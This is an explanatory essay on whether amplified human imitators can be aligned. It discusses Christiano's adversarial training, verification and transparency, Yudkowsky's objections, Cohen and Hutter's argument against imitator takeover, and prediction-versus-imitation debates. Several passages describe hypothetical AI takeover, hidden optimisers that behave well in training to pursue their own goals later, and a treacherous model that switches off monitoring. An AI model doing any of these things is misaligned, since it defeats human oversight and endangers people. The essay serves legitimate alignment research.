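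In *Inaccessible Information*, Christiano (2020) later imagined a model that is very good at predicting what Alice will say next, perhaps because it represents her thoughts in detail. Developers can check its predictions against what she says, but this doesn't give them a way to get the model to report what she is thinking. A good imitator of H could likewise contain a great deal of knowledge that its overseer needs but can't access.

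By 2025, researchers had worked out fairly detailed versions of oversight based on debate, in which one AI system points out flaws in another's answer so that a human judge can mark it down. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out how a developer might argue that a system trained this way is safe. Under the sketch's assumptions, training keeps the share of bad outputs below some limit, and continued training during use keeps it there. The sketch concludes that debate might be sufficient in low-stakes settings, where a few mistakes are acceptable.

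That claim is more precise than any Christiano could make in 2018, but it is narrower than what amplification needs, since even one successful act of sabotage might be unacceptable. Debate also needs a judge who can answer simple questions correctly, and people may be systematically biased even about those. One sceptic complained that the method seems to assume alignment in many places, for example by giving the debaters the goal of finding the truth.

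### Ruling out the worst case

A model can do well on every output its overseer examines and still do something terrible in a situation that never came up in training. In a February 2018 essay, Christiano described three kinds of technique for preventing this: adversarial training, verification and transparency. All three are meant to produce a model that never gives an output its overseer would judge catastrophic.

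He thought this might be easier than it sounds because the model can leave a wide margin instead of finding the exact edge of acceptable behaviour. If it is unsure whether an action would disable the people supervising it, it can decline to act, even if H would have seen that the action was fine. This makes it a less accurate but safer imitator of H. A critic replied that the model no longer has this margin when people use AI for something as large as preventing a nuclear war, because then avoiding catastrophe is part of every decision.

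**Adversarial training.** An adversary, which may be another AI system, searches for inputs that would make the model behave catastrophically. The developers add these inputs to the training data and repeat the search until it finds no more. But the adversary may have missed some. Christiano gave the example of a search that takes 2ᴺ seconds to find the Nth failure. It would find the twentieth after about 12 days and the thirtieth after 34 years, so a search a thousand times faster would find only about ten more failures in the same time.

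The adversary's task is easier if it can change the model's internal states as well as its inputs. The developers could also count the adversary as successful when it merely gets the model to start reasoning in a way that could lead to catastrophe in other situations. Amplification can make the adversary stronger too.

In 2022, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* tested adversarial training on a small language task. One model suggested ways to continue a story, and a classifier had to filter out continuations in which somebody got hurt. People used a special tool to look for injuries that the classifier missed, and the researchers trained the classifier on those examples. The researchers concluded that they could set the filter very conservatively, which is the kind of wide margin Christiano had in mind. However, people can usually recognise an injury when they read about one,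 and nobody has a comparably simple test for harmful optimisation.

A year later, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, gave a worse picture of machine learning in general. It reported that all contemporary systems, including game-playing programs far better than any human, were vulnerable to adversarial attack. Safety researchers had often assumed that systems would become robust as they became more capable, but FAR.AI warned that worst-case performance might continue to lag behind average performance.

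A Go program that loses to a strange strategy has failed benignly in Christiano's sense, so this doesn't refute him. But developers evidently can't assume that a capable model will be reliable. The 2025 debate sketch still said only that stronger methods for finding situations where a model goes wrong might extend its argument.

In verification, developers try to prove that no input leads to bad behaviour. Proofs about large models are very hard, and they require an exact definition of bad behaviour. Christiano suggested using a slow, trusted model of the overseer as the definition. If developers had such a model for H, amplification could turn it into a trusted model of H with assistants, which could serve as the definition for the next round. A commenter objected that most verification methods need unlimited fast access to the definition, and that consulting this one would take a lot of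 computation. Christiano expected this to make verification only somewhat more computationally demanding, since the definition would not be much slower than the model being tested.

**Transparency.** Developers can also look inside the model. Christiano gave the example of aliens who bred humans to do mathematics. The aliens might conclude from our behaviour alone that we always solve the problems they give us. If they could read our thoughts, they might find that we do so only out of fear and would stop as soon as we saw a way to escape.

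Christiano was particularly hopeful about using transparency against malign failures. A malign failure requires intelligence, and gradient descent makes part of a model intelligent only if that part does something during training. A dangerous part should therefore be active in some form on the training data, where developers can look for it. But developers might train away every failure they understand and leave the ones they don't. Christiano said that if his methods were at all shaky and transparency revealed one potential catastrophe, he would treat it as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

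Christiano suggested combining these techniques with amplification by having the overseer spend about half its training on one kind of task, checking that the current model is benign. A commenter had worried that an overseer that does well on average might still miss an obscure fault in the one model that matters. Christiano replied that an overseer that kept failing at half its work would not be doing well on average. The commenter then pointed out that even if most models produced during training are benign, a few may not be. Christiano proposed stopping training once a model seems good and examining that model for much longer. He added that "we are just screwed anyway" if the overseer can't do this kind of checking at all.

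### Do the supports assume what they are meant to provide?

Yudkowsky's overall objection was that amplification can't produce an aligned, powerful AI "unless you already have an aligned superintelligence". In a later discussion he applied this objection to oversight. He argued that if people could inspect each step of a machine's reasoning and know that the steps would add up to something intelligent and trustworthy, they would already understand how to build such a machine directly. He compared this to the invention of the aeroplane, for which engineers had to understand aerodynamics rather than join birds into larger and larger flocks.

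Christiano didn't see why the remaining problems should be as hard as solving alignment from scratch. An overseer only has to judge a system weaker than itself, and it can reject anything suspicious without knowing how to build a better system. He also thought alternative approaches would run into the same difficulties, because any project that trains powerful models has to understand harmful optimisation. This is a reason to work on the problems, but not much evidence that amplification can solve them.

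Christiano hoped alignment would resemble cryptography. A good encryption library takes a lot of work to write, but once it works, people can keep up with faster computers by choosing larger security settings. Most of the work on alignment might likewise come early, on small systems whose failures do no lasting harm. Christiano put the chance of this at more than one in three, and thought Yudkowsky was more than 90% confident that it was false. But he also put significant probability on a future in which alignment needs constant improvised repairs, and he wanted to prepare for that too.

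Even if both supports work, a harmless imitator may still be too poor to amplify into anything useful. A model that answers "I don't know" to every question is harmless, but a million copies of it couldn't answer any question either. Yudkowsky's test case was Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that relies on calculus. He imagined workers who start the day knowing only arithmetic, can learn algebra by the evening, and then stop. He couldn't see how any number of them would invent the method, unless they were following the steps of a program that none of them understood.

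Christiano thought people with only a short time each would eventually converge on good enough answers, and he offered to run experiments on tasks they could both agree were hard. He admitted he was betting on how far thinking can be split into pieces. He also agreed that the workers might carry out harmful optimisation without meaning to, and that in this case "we're back to square one".

Combining answers can make up for some kinds of stupidity. If each copy of a model gets a question wrong 10% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority vote of three copies is wrong 2.8% of the time, and a vote of five 0.9%. But copies of the same model tend to misread the same diagram in the same way, and voting doesn't correct a mistake they share. H then has to notice the mistake or split the question differently.

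Christiano did not claim to have solved any of this. He called the worst-case problem one of the most likely reasons that aligning systems built with current methods might be impossible. He told Yudkowsky that he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed" if someone convinced him that either informed oversight or reliability was impossible. Yudkowsky had given reasons to think both would be very hard, but had not shown that either was impossible.

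## Cohen and Hutter's case that a capable imitator of humans is safe

Yudkowsky and Christiano both doubt that developers will have exact imitators when they need them. Michael Cohen of the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind asked what a very good imitator would do if somebody built one. They accepted that it could be extremely capable, but argued that it would still be very unlikely to cause human extinction. The journal *AI Magazine* published their paper in November 2025, but a preprint was public by April 2024.

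If Cohen and Hutter are right, developers have less reason to distrust a superhuman imitator than Yudkowsky thought, because it could be far better than any person at predicting people and use this ability only to imitate them. Their argument doesn't remove his worry that dangerous AI may arrive before good imitators do.

### Why a takeover would be bad imitation

No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they did. An imitator that took control and then caused or allowed human extinction would be imitating any person extremely poorly, and the failure would be easy to recognise. An advanced imitator probably imitates people well, so it probably won't do this.

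In reinforcement learning, developers reward a result, and a more capable system may find more extreme ways to get it. If seizing power would bring more reward, better training can bring the system closer to seizing power. In imitation learning, an attempted takeover is a prediction error, so training pushes the model away from it. H has never answered a question about design risks by trying to seize the electricity grid. A model that gives this response a noticeable probability must give less to the responses H does write, which raises its log loss.

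Cohen and Hutter therefore put the burden of proof on anyone who predicts a catastrophe, who has to explain how strong optimisation for a safe target could produce an unsafe result and should make every step plausible. They do think that agents trained to plan competently over the long term could cause extinction. They want governments to restrict the spread of those agents, and not to delay that effort by adding burdensome rules for imitators.

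When Vasco Grilo posted a link to Cohen and Hutter's preprint on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, Matthew Barnett agreed with its conclusion but called the argument weak. He wrote that no human has taken control of humanity because no human has been able to, so there is no evidence about what people would do if they suddenly had the power. Grilo replied that most people stop wanting more at some point, and that somebody with $10 million would not take large risks to turn it into $10 trillion. Barnett said he would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people would take the $10 trillion without broad consent, given the chance.

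Barnett is right that the historical record shows little about people's intentions. The argument that an imitator wouldn't cause human extinction holds up better against his objection than the argument that it wouldn't take over, because even a tyrant usually has friends, family and a wish for admirers. But this is a narrow kind of safety, since people do lie, cut corners and sabotage their employers, and an imitator could do the same while imitating someone very well.

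Geoffrey Miller objected that some people want human extinction, or at least the deaths of a large part of humanity, and that somebody could train a model to imitate them. Grilo thought such people probably could not afford the most powerful models. The objection is simpler to answer for amplification, because the developers choose H. But the case for its safety then depends on H's character, with little support from facts about humanity in general.

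### Optimal planning as a simpler explanation

Cohen and Hutter then answered six arguments for the opposite conclusion. In most of them, some part of the imitator takes over its behaviour. In Christiano's argument, intelligent beings inside one of the predictor's hypotheses feed it well-timed mistakes. In one from the writer Gwern Branwen, the imitator comes to believe it is a character in a story about a superintelligence. In Yudkowsky's, the ability to simulate human planning brings with it a planner that seizes control. In a fourth, adapted from work by Hubinger and colleagues, a hidden optimiser imitates people during training so that it can pursue its own goal later.

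A fifth comes from the AI researcher David Krueger, who argued in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) that a flexible model trained on human decisions would probably learn something close to the process behind them, and that this process includes planning. Learning systems often favour simple explanations of their data, and a general method of planning can be a simpler explanation of what someone does than a long table of situations and responses. But the model is unlikely to learn exactly the right method, and small errors might be dangerous. For example, a person may plan only a limited time ahead, while the model learns to plan in the same way but with no time limit. If H wants to finish a design review by the end of the shift, such a model might try to make sure that nobody could ever interfere with a review again.

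Krueger was quite uncertain about how much this mattered. People may base their decisions on information the model doesn't have, in which case it might learn something that looks very different from planning. An approximate copy might also be good enough, or developers might deliberately use models that don't easily learn to plan.

In a later discussion he explained that he worried about superhuman planning because it is presumably simpler than human planning. A commenter replied that the data would rule it out almost immediately, because H would have behaved very differently if H were the sort of planner who takes over the world to achieve a goal.

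To see how fast this could happen, suppose a predictor starts out treating unlimited planning as a thousand times more likely than human-like planning, because it is simpler. Suppose also that each of H's ordinary decisions has a probability of 50% if H plans like a human and 1% if H plans without limits. Each decision then shifts the odds toward human-like planning by a factor of 50, so human-like planning is ahead after two decisions. The odds shift much more slowly between hypotheses that differ less. The commenter accepted that the hypothesis of human-like planning for a slightly wrong goal might survive for some time.

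Krueger called this a very good argument but was not sure how decisive it was. The commenter had described an ideal predictor that weighs every hypothesis by its past success, whereas Krueger was thinking of a neural network that learns partly through sudden insights. Such a network might discover planning in general and only later add the limits and shortcuts of human planning, which would leave a dangerous period in between.

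During that period, though, the network is only assigning probabilities to things H has already done. It has little opportunity to do harm unless the developers deploy it too early. The danger would be greater if the planning part could protect itself from further training, but someone would have to argue separately that it could.

Cohen and Hutter state Krueger's idea more precisely. "Accomplish X optimally" is often a simpler rule than "accomplish X as a human would", so an imitator may adopt the simpler rule, and the optimal way to accomplish almost anything involves taking control of the world. They compare this with a common objection to worries about AI, that a machine clever enough to take over the world should be able to work out what people want. They think the objection fails for reinforcement learners, which may understand people well but still choose whatever brings the most reward.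 The objection is stronger for an imitator, because its training selects for imitating people accurately, so an imitator capable of taking over the world should be able to tell a human plan from an optimal one.

The two rules agree in some situations. If H never makes a mistake when adding up costs, "gives the correct total" fits those records as well as "gives the total H would give". Cohen and Hutter answer that a predictor has to fit all of its data, and that a model that acts like H in most situations but like an ideal planner in a few special ones would be strangely cumbersome. Developers also couldn't easily collect data in which every action was optimal, since people generally can't recognise optimal actions.

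They also think the argument confuses two kinds of competence. One is careful, sensible work, such as agonising for hours over the wording of a paper, and the other is using every available resource to make sure of the result. H does arithmetic competently in the first sense but has never, for example, seized a data centre to check a total, so the records don't support the dangerous rule even where H makes no mistakes.

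A messy learning system might still settle on the wrong one of two very similar explanations. Cohen and Hutter reply that training scores each explanation on its own predictions, and that if a small change would improve them, an advanced learner will probably make it. This reply works if the two explanations make different predictions on some training example. But a planner that looks a week ahead and one that looks a year ahead may write the same list of risks in a one-hour shift. If they do, their loss is the same, and the learner has to choose between them by simplicity, as Krueger feared, although neither resembles an unlimited planner.

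### A goal-directed part inside the predictor

The sixth argument comes from a 2008 essay by Yudkowsky. Predicting someone well can require decisions about what to think about. A system predicting H's review of a design might concentrate on the wiring diagram or on mistakes H has made before. Some part of the system has to make these choices with the goal of predicting accurately. Most goals are easier to achieve with control over humanity and all its resources, so that part would notice this and try to take control.

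Cohen and Hutter point out that the step about control is most convincing for long-term goals, and an accurate prediction is a very short-term one. Their main reply concerns what this part would believe about the effects of its own choices. They compare two models it might form, which they call N and M:

| | Model N | Model M |
|---|---|---|
| What a choice affects | The computation that produces the prediction | A particular computer on Earth, and through it the outside world |
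| When the effects stop mattering | When the prediction is finished | No fixed time |
| What the outside world is | Something to predict | Something to predict and to influence |
| Does it fit past experience? | Yes | Yes |

Model N is enough for the part to work out which choices lead to accurate predictions, because nothing that happens after a prediction is finished can make it more accurate. Cohen and Hutter argue that Model N is also much simpler than Model M, so the part is unlikely to take Model M seriously. If the part believes Model N, it doesn't think it can affect the outside world and has no reason to try.

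Both models fit past experience only if the part's choices have never visibly affected the outside world before a prediction was finished. Computers can have unintended effects, like the radio signals from Yudkowsky's cube-solving program, but such an effect is unlikely to happen by accident because engineers work hard to make hardware follow its specifications under normal use. A part that believes Model N also won't look for one.

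Cohen and Hutter argue that Model M requires more than a good understanding of the world. To predict people, the system needs a detailed model of Earth, including the computer it runs on. But that model covers only what the part actually does, and to make a choice, the part also needs to predict what would happen if it did something else. It would have to find the right computer in the model of Earth and change that computer's state to match each option. The model's physics doesn't specify this connection, so it has to be added, which makes Model M more complex.

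This argument is fairly convincing for a part that learns only from the results of its own choices, but less so for one that can reason from general knowledge, as an engineer does when predicting how a new machine will behave. People have written a great deal about how prediction programs work and where they run, and an imitator of those people has to model what they know. Cohen and Hutter don't estimate how much more complex Model M would be, so it is hard to tell how much such knowledge it would take to outweigh the added complexity.

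Amplification also produces training data in which a model's outputs influence a person. H reads an answer from a copy of A0 and then writes something that A1 has to learn to predict. This influence doesn't help a part of the model that optimizes only the current prediction, because it comes too late. But if that part's goal included later predictions, it might learn that some answers make H easier to predict.

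### What good imitation costs

Yudkowsky could accept Cohen and Hutter's central argument and still reject amplification. They assume that an advanced imitator will imitate people well. Yudkowsky thinks achieving this is the hard step, and Cohen and Hutter don't try to show that developers can build such an imitator in time.

Cohen had earlier tried to prove that a learner can become a good imitator without doing anything terrible while it learns. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes an imitator that keeps several plausible models of the person it is learning from. It takes each possible action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. These probabilities add up to less than 100%, and with the remaining probability, the imitator asks the person what to do.

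Suppose one model of H assigns a 70% chance to asking about backups and 30% to asking about the schedule. A second, treacherous model assigns 20% and 30% to those questions, and the other 50% to switching off the monitoring system. The imitator asks about backups 20% of the time and about the schedule 30% of the time. It never switches off the monitoring system, because the first model assigns that no chance. The remaining 50% of the time, it consults H.

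Cohen and colleagues proved that if an event would be unlikely with the person acting the whole time, its probability also has an upper limit when the imitator acts instead. The imitator asks for help less often as it learns. The result doesn't require the world to reset after a mistake, so it applies even when some mistakes are permanent.

The proof requires the true model of the person to be among the hypotheses the imitator considers. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), the post that announced the result, Cohen wrote that the imitator "can just be bigger than the demonstrator that it's modeling". He thus accepts Yudkowsky's premise that an exact imitator must be able to consider hypotheses as complex as a human brain. The theorem limits what such a learner would do but does not establish whether building one is practical.

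A commenter on the post worried that the imitator would have to ask too many questions. In one example, the imitator has N hypotheses about a person, only one of them true, and faces N decisions. On one decision, all the false hypotheses predict the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a different false hypothesis predicts something other than the right action. The imitator can't tell which decision is the dangerous one, so it has to ask every time. In such cases, the number of questions is inversely proportional to the probability the imitator initially assigned to the true hypothesis. The commenter thought this probability was likely below one in 2 to the power of 100 trillion.

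Cohen found the example preposterous as a picture of the real world. He thought most false hypotheses would fail almost immediately, since few could predict even one paragraph of what a person writes. The important number after that would be how likely the true hypothesis is compared with the treacherous ones that also predict well. Nobody knows this ratio, but a commenter saw a significant chance that the treacherous hypotheses were together at least 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times as likely as the true one, which would make the method impractical.

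Ordinary neural networks don't use this method. The theorem's imitator avoids a treacherous hypothesis by comparing it with others. Training a network is more like searching for a single good hypothesis and then running it, so if the search finds a treacherous one, the network has no others to compare it with.

Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, cited Cohen and Hutter's paper but suspected that imitation learning with massive neural networks was not safe by default. He accepted Yudkowsky's argument that a predictor of people might contain a hidden optimiser more intelligent than they are. He still considered faithful imitation the most promising route to alignment, and thought developers could make the prediction task easy enough for training to favour a simple simulation of the person over such an optimiser. They would first give the model recordings of the person's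 brain activity along with each situation. The recordings would become more out of date as training continued, so the model would have to infer more. Wyeth wanted developers to train this model from scratch, because a large existing model might already be much smarter than the person. He acknowledged that they would have to construct the environment very carefully so that the model did not also have to predict the rest of the world.

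### When the target is no longer a person

From A1 onwards, the target is a system led by a human. With two helpers per round, A10 stands in for 2,047 people who have never worked together in this way. No human has ever taken over the world, but there has also never been a system like this one to judge by. Barnett's point about ability also matters more here, because amplification is meant to give the system abilities that no person has had.

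A more general version of Cohen and Hutter's argument does carry over. If a system would never do something, a good enough imitation of it won't either. This supports the distillation step in Christiano's induction but not the amplification step, where the developers still have to show that H and the copies together are benign. If A9 has learned to leave certain risks off its lists and H doesn't notice, a perfect A10 will leave them off too, and better training would make A10 reproduce the fault more reliably.

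Applying the theorem to a whole tree of people would also be demanding. Suppose it guarantees that an imitator is at most 1% more likely than H to do any particular thing. Across 2,047 independent imitators, the combined limit is 1.01 to the power of 2,047, or about 700 million, which is too large to be useful. To keep the combined factor below three, each imitator would have to stay within about one part in 2,000. A commenter thought the number of questions would rise at least in proportion to this precision. Cohen agreed that the limits for successive rounds could probably be chained together but would definitely grow.

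Cohen and Hutter's argument doesn't apply if the developers distil by approval instead, because the model is then a reinforcement learner. It also doesn't directly cover systems that developers train first by imitation and then by reward. In *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (2025), Cohen, Hutter and colleagues were more pessimistic about using an imitator to restrain such a system.

### Safety and the limits of imitation

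Barnett had a different reason for thinking imitators were probably safe. He thought they wouldn't become powerful enough to take over. He didn't consider this much of a recommendation, since anyone can propose a safe AI by limiting what it can do. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, likewise saw no reason to expect a pure imitator to become more capable than the people it learned from. They preferred to have a model predict people it had never seen, such as people who might exist under some specified condition. Those people could be more capable than anyone in the training data, though no more capable than a human could conceivably be.

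Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, developed this objection in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), where "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence. He agreed that systems which imitate people are not ruthless by default, because most people are not ruthless. But he thought that only a system which searches for ways to achieve its goals could go arbitrarily far beyond human data. He expected developers to build one eventually, either by changing language models or by replacing them, and thought it would be ruthless unless somebody found a way to prevent this. On this view, Cohen and Hutter may be right that imitators are safe, but that would not make the future much safer.

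Byrnes attributed the abilities of language models almost entirely to imitation. A commenter objected that reinforcement learning was making up a growing share of their training. Another dispute was over whether imitation could capture how people learn. Byrnes thought a model could imitate a person today, and the same person after a month of studying an area of mathematics, but not the learning in between.

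Byrnes had already argued about this with Wyeth, using chess as a test. He felt strongly that a model shown every stage of the program AlphaZero's improvement from beginner to grandmaster could not continue the improvement by itself until it was far better than any human. Wyeth at first agreed, but said that future imitation learners could do it if they had the same chess simulator and played about as many games. Wyeth wanted imitators that stay faithful over long periods and learn new things as people do. Byrnes warned that if developers added some other method of learning, they would lose the safety of pure imitation. For example, a Pac-Man player trained to copy people who were nice to the ghosts would soon stop being nice if it went on to learn from the score.

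Amplification is meant to avoid this choice by improving the target instead of changing the training objective. A commenter asked Byrnes whether capable adults who remember nothing for longer than an hour could still invent things by taking obsessive notes, which is close to asking whether amplification can produce new discoveries. Replying to a similar suggestion, Byrnes said that something has to decide which new ideas are worth keeping, and that over a long enough time it would need to decide based on results. In amplification, H and the copies of H make these decisions. The commenter thought that people could supply the necessary goal-directed thinking without becoming ruthless, because they also have social instincts, and that a good enough imitator might do the same.

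## Is predicting a person harder than being one?

Yudkowsky's case against exact imitation began with the claim that copying someone perfectly is harder than outdoing them. In 2018 he argued for it mostly by analogy, as with the Go master Shusaku. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) restated it as a claim about computation. He discussed OpenAI's GPT models, which learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of internet text. He was answering people who thought a model trained on human text could never become more capable than the people who wrote it.

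### A product and its factors

Yudkowsky supposed that somewhere on the internet there is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes and then the primes themselves. To write a line, the author picks two primes, say 83 and 97, multiplies them and writes "8051, 83, 97". Someone predicting the line sees 8051 first and has to factor it to know what comes next.

The predictor could try each prime in turn, which would take 23 divisions to reach 83 and one more to find 97. (A quicker way is to notice that 8051 is 90² − 7², or 83 × 97.) The author did a single multiplication. If the primes had 300 digits each, the author's computer would still multiply them in well under a second, but nobody has published a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product.

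The predictor doesn't lack information. Suppose the author is equally likely to pick any pair of different two-digit primes. There are 21 such primes and therefore 210 pairs, so the lowest possible average log loss for a line is ln 210, or about 5.35, whatever order the numbers come in. A perfect predictor has a loss of 5.35 on whichever comes first, the primes or the product, and zero on the other. A predictor that had learned how often each product and each pair occurs, but had not learned how they are related, would have a loss of 5.35 on the primes and another 5.35 on the product.

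*Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (2024) used this asymmetry to build a test. Each line of data gave two primes and then their product with the digits reversed, as in "0019 × 0023 ↔ 73400000". The researchers trained some GPT models on the lines forwards and others on the lines backwards. The information is the same in both directions, but a model reading forwards only has to multiply.

*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) made the point formally. A program can generate lines that give a number and then its prime factors, with exactly the right frequencies, by choosing random primes and multiplying them. But an ordinary language model writes one token at a time, and if it could generate these lines efficiently and correctly, anyone could factor a number m by asking it to complete "The prime factors of m are". So if factoring is as hard as cryptographers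 believe, then for long enough numbers an efficient model's output must be almost completely different from the program's. The statistical distance between them is at least 0.99, where 1 means no overlap.

The difficulty disappears if the writer can remember something it hasn't written down. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) examines what a program can generate one token at a time. It cites Wu's earlier observation that a program with no memory beyond the visible text can't write a number followed by its prime factors unless factoring is easy. With a private memory, the program could choose 83 and 97, remember them, and then write 8051, as the author does. A language model that writes private notes before it answers could do the same, but a record of finished lines doesn't show it how.

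Several of Yudkowsky's other examples also depend on knowledge or work that the reader can't see. People may spend hours on a piece of text, while GPT-4 had to predict each token in roughly as many steps as it had layers. Scientific papers report results that perhaps nobody could have predicted. A person asked to make up words can say anything, such as "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo", but a predictor would have to be extraordinary to give "mongo" a 20% chance, even with the first three words and the speaker's entire social media history.

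### Acting, predicting and passing a test

Developers could want three different things from an imitator. They could want it to behave like the person, which means drawing one sample from the range of things the person might do. They could want the probability of what the person actually did, which is what log loss scores. Or they could want something that a judge of limited ability can't tell from the person's work. The amount of work involved can be very different:

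| Task | A product and its factors | A made-up word |
|---|---|---|
| Draw one sample | Choose two primes and multiply them | Say anything |
| Give the probability of what the person did | Factor the product | Infer the word from everything known about the speaker |
| Fool a limited judge | Choose believable primes and multiply correctly | Invent a word in the same style |

Amplification only needs samples. When H asks a copy of A0 which components have no backup, the copy has to write an answer that H might have written, and H doesn't need to know how probable that answer was. But the developers need probabilities to train A0 by log loss. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* explains why they can't score a sample instead. The record contains one answer from H, and A0's sample will almost certainly be different, but that is very little evidence about whether H might have written the sample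 on another occasion. So the developers check what probability A0 gave to the answer H wrote.

Finding that probability can take far more computation than drawing a sample. Suppose a perfect simulation of H writes a 20-word answer, with five equally likely choices for each word. Each run produces one answer. To estimate the probability of the recorded answer by counting how often it came up, the developers would need on the order of 5²⁰ runs, or about 95 trillion. If they instead tried to predict just the last word by discarding every run that didn't match the first 19 words, they would keep only about one run in 19 trillion. Wyeth noted that more sophisticated methods exist but tend to have the same trouble when there are many possibilities.

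A language model gives a probability for each token directly, so it doesn't need trillions of runs, but it still has to work out which continuations are likely. It then generates text by sampling from these predictions, so if it can't predict the factors of 8051, it can't write them either.

Yudkowsky thought that GPTs had a much harder task than a generator trained to fool a judge. Christiano replied in a comment on the essay that the generator's task is even harder than prediction if it has to continue a text it has been given. They seem to have had different set-ups in mind. A generator that writes the whole line can choose two primes and then multiply them. One that is given "8051" has to continue with 83 and 97, because a judge who can multiply will reject anything else. A predictor that can't factor 8051 can still reduce its loss by spreading its probability over a few likely primes.

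The copies in amplification also have to continue from a question, but H starts from the same question. If it is "What are the factors of 8051?", H has to factor the number, so a copy that does so needs no ability H lacks. The copy is only at a disadvantage where H's private thoughts affect what H writes before H has explained them. For example, H might think for forty minutes, decide that the worst risks all involve the cooling pump, and begin the answer with "Everything on this list". To predict that opening confidently, a copy would have to do much of H's thinking before it wrote a word. The disadvantage is smaller if the copy can also work on the problem before it answers. Yudkowsky's asymmetry is therefore weaker for questions and answers than for text from the internet, where readers often see a result without the problem that led to it.

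### Falling short of the best possible loss

A predictor can be far from the best possible loss and still act well. Suppose H labels every report with a tag that a good cipher calculates from the report's number and a secret password. A predictor with unlimited computing power could work out the password from earlier reports and predict every tag exactly. A realistic predictor would treat a 20-bit tag as one of about a million equally likely possibilities, and so have a loss of 13.9 on the tag alone. When it wrote a report in H's place, it would make up a tag, and nobody without the password could tell it from a real one.

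Data like these tags has pseudoentropy, which means that it looks more random than it is to any efficient observer. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* builds on a link that Vadhan and Zheng found between pseudoentropy and how hard it is to sample one part of some data given the rest.

The made-up tag is fine as long as people use it only as a label. If a colleague has the password and uses the tag to confirm that H wrote the report, the imitation fails. Factors differ from the tag because anyone can check them by multiplying. So whether the behaviour is acceptable depends both on the size of the shortfall and on whether anybody relies on the part that the model failed to predict.

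Log loss gives every word equal weight, even though some words matter more to readers. One commenter gave the example of a sentence that begins "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of". Readers care whether the model knows the country, but predicting "rainy" counts just as much in training. In a 500-word answer about design risks, a model that lowers the probability of the faulty component's name from 90% to 1% adds 4.5 to its loss. If it also reduces its loss on each of the other words by 0.01 on average, it subtracts about 5.0. Its total loss is then lower than before, even though it would usually name the wrong component.

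Good predictions can also lead to bad behaviour when the model acts on them. During training it reads text that people wrote, but when it acts, it continues from its own words. A commenter who agreed with the AI researcher Yann LeCun on this point described ChatGPT analysing a chess game and wrongly stating that a queen had been captured. The model then treated the mistake as true, and its later moves made less and less sense. Another commenter answered that people also make such mistakes while thinking, and that a model could be given the same chance to notice and correct them.

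### Replies to the essay

Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that GPTs are best thought of as predictors and that they would become much smarter than humans in the limit. But he objected to judging a model by how hard its task is to do perfectly when the model is nowhere near perfect. He imagined playing rock paper scissors when you can see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted with RSA, a widely used cipher. Perfect play requires breaking the cipher, so in one sense the game is much harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But a player that wins 33% of the time hasn't done anything difficult. Christiano thought matching GPT-4's loss on its own task was probably much easier than matching a human at human tasks.

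He also distinguished between a model that thinks in order to predict people and one that thinks by predicting them. A model could predict directly how a news story will turn out, or it could predict what a person would write while reasoning about the story step by step. If the written reasoning leads to better answers than direct prediction, some of the model's ability comes from copying useful human steps. A near-perfect predictor would gain little from these steps, but Christiano expected AI to transform the world well before it became that accurate.

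Jan Kulveit, another AI researcher, objected to Yudkowsky's statement that it was "naked mathematical truth" that GPTs have a harder task than being a human. He argued that human brains also predict their sensory inputs, and that nobody does this perfectly. He gave the example of a friend who had worked on the data analysis that led to the detection of the Higgs boson, which required predicting the combined results of a very large number of particle collisions. Kulveit concluded that being human is an open-ended task too. Comparing its difficulty with that of a GPT's task requires specifying how well each must be done. Even then, neither may be clearly harder, since people would fail at GPT-4's task if held to GPT-4's level, and GPT-4 would fail at the human task.

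Kulveit thought that a system's resource limits are a better guide to what it will learn than the loss function. If a person makes the same mistake repeatedly, the easiest way to predict it may be to copy the process that causes it. Predicting a random slip would be more like predicting lottery numbers, and a system with limited computing power would do better to use that power on something else.

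Yudkowsky answered that he had meant that "being an actual human is not enough to solve GPT's task". He agreed that the claim would be false if it compared perfect performance on the two tasks, but said he had not been making that comparison. The argument resumed in a later review of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. Kulveit still considered the step invalid as written. Another reader took it to mean that GPT's task is harder than matching human performance on that task, and Yudkowsky confirmed that he had meant this.

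On that reading the claim is correct, and it refutes the idea that learning from human text limits a model to human ability, since a model can keep lowering its loss by becoming better than people at inference. But the difficulty of perfect prediction doesn't show how capable a model must be before its imitation of H is good enough to use, and Yudkowsky's 2018 argument against approximate imitation depends on that.

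Another exchange was about how much the order of the text matters. A commenter called titotal imagined a future GPT trained only on chess games between humans. The commenter expected it to use its computing power to model Magnus Carlsen's psychology and to lose badly to Stockfish, a program built to win. Tom Shlomi replied that texts often give the outcome before the events that led to it. If the game records named the winner before listing the moves, a good enough predictor could play at a superhuman level when told that its side would win. In the extreme case, a perfect predictor of texts that list a circuit's outputs before its inputs could solve any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Shlomi didn't expect real models to get that far, but he attributed this to their training and architecture rather than the loss function.

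The chess example is weaker than the one about circuits. If White wins half of the recorded games, learning that White won can at most double the probability of any particular move, so a brilliant move that people play once in a million games would still be extremely rare. By contrast, 8051 is the product of only one pair of primes, which is why a text that begins with it is so hard to predict.

### Making prediction easier

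Wyeth hoped that recordings of H's brain activity would make prediction easy enough for training to favour a simulation of H over a hidden optimiser. He accepted that prediction is usually harder than sampling, but pointed out that the two are equally hard if the person is deterministic (the same inputs always lead to the same action). One run of a perfect simulation then gives the only possible action, which has a probability of 100%.

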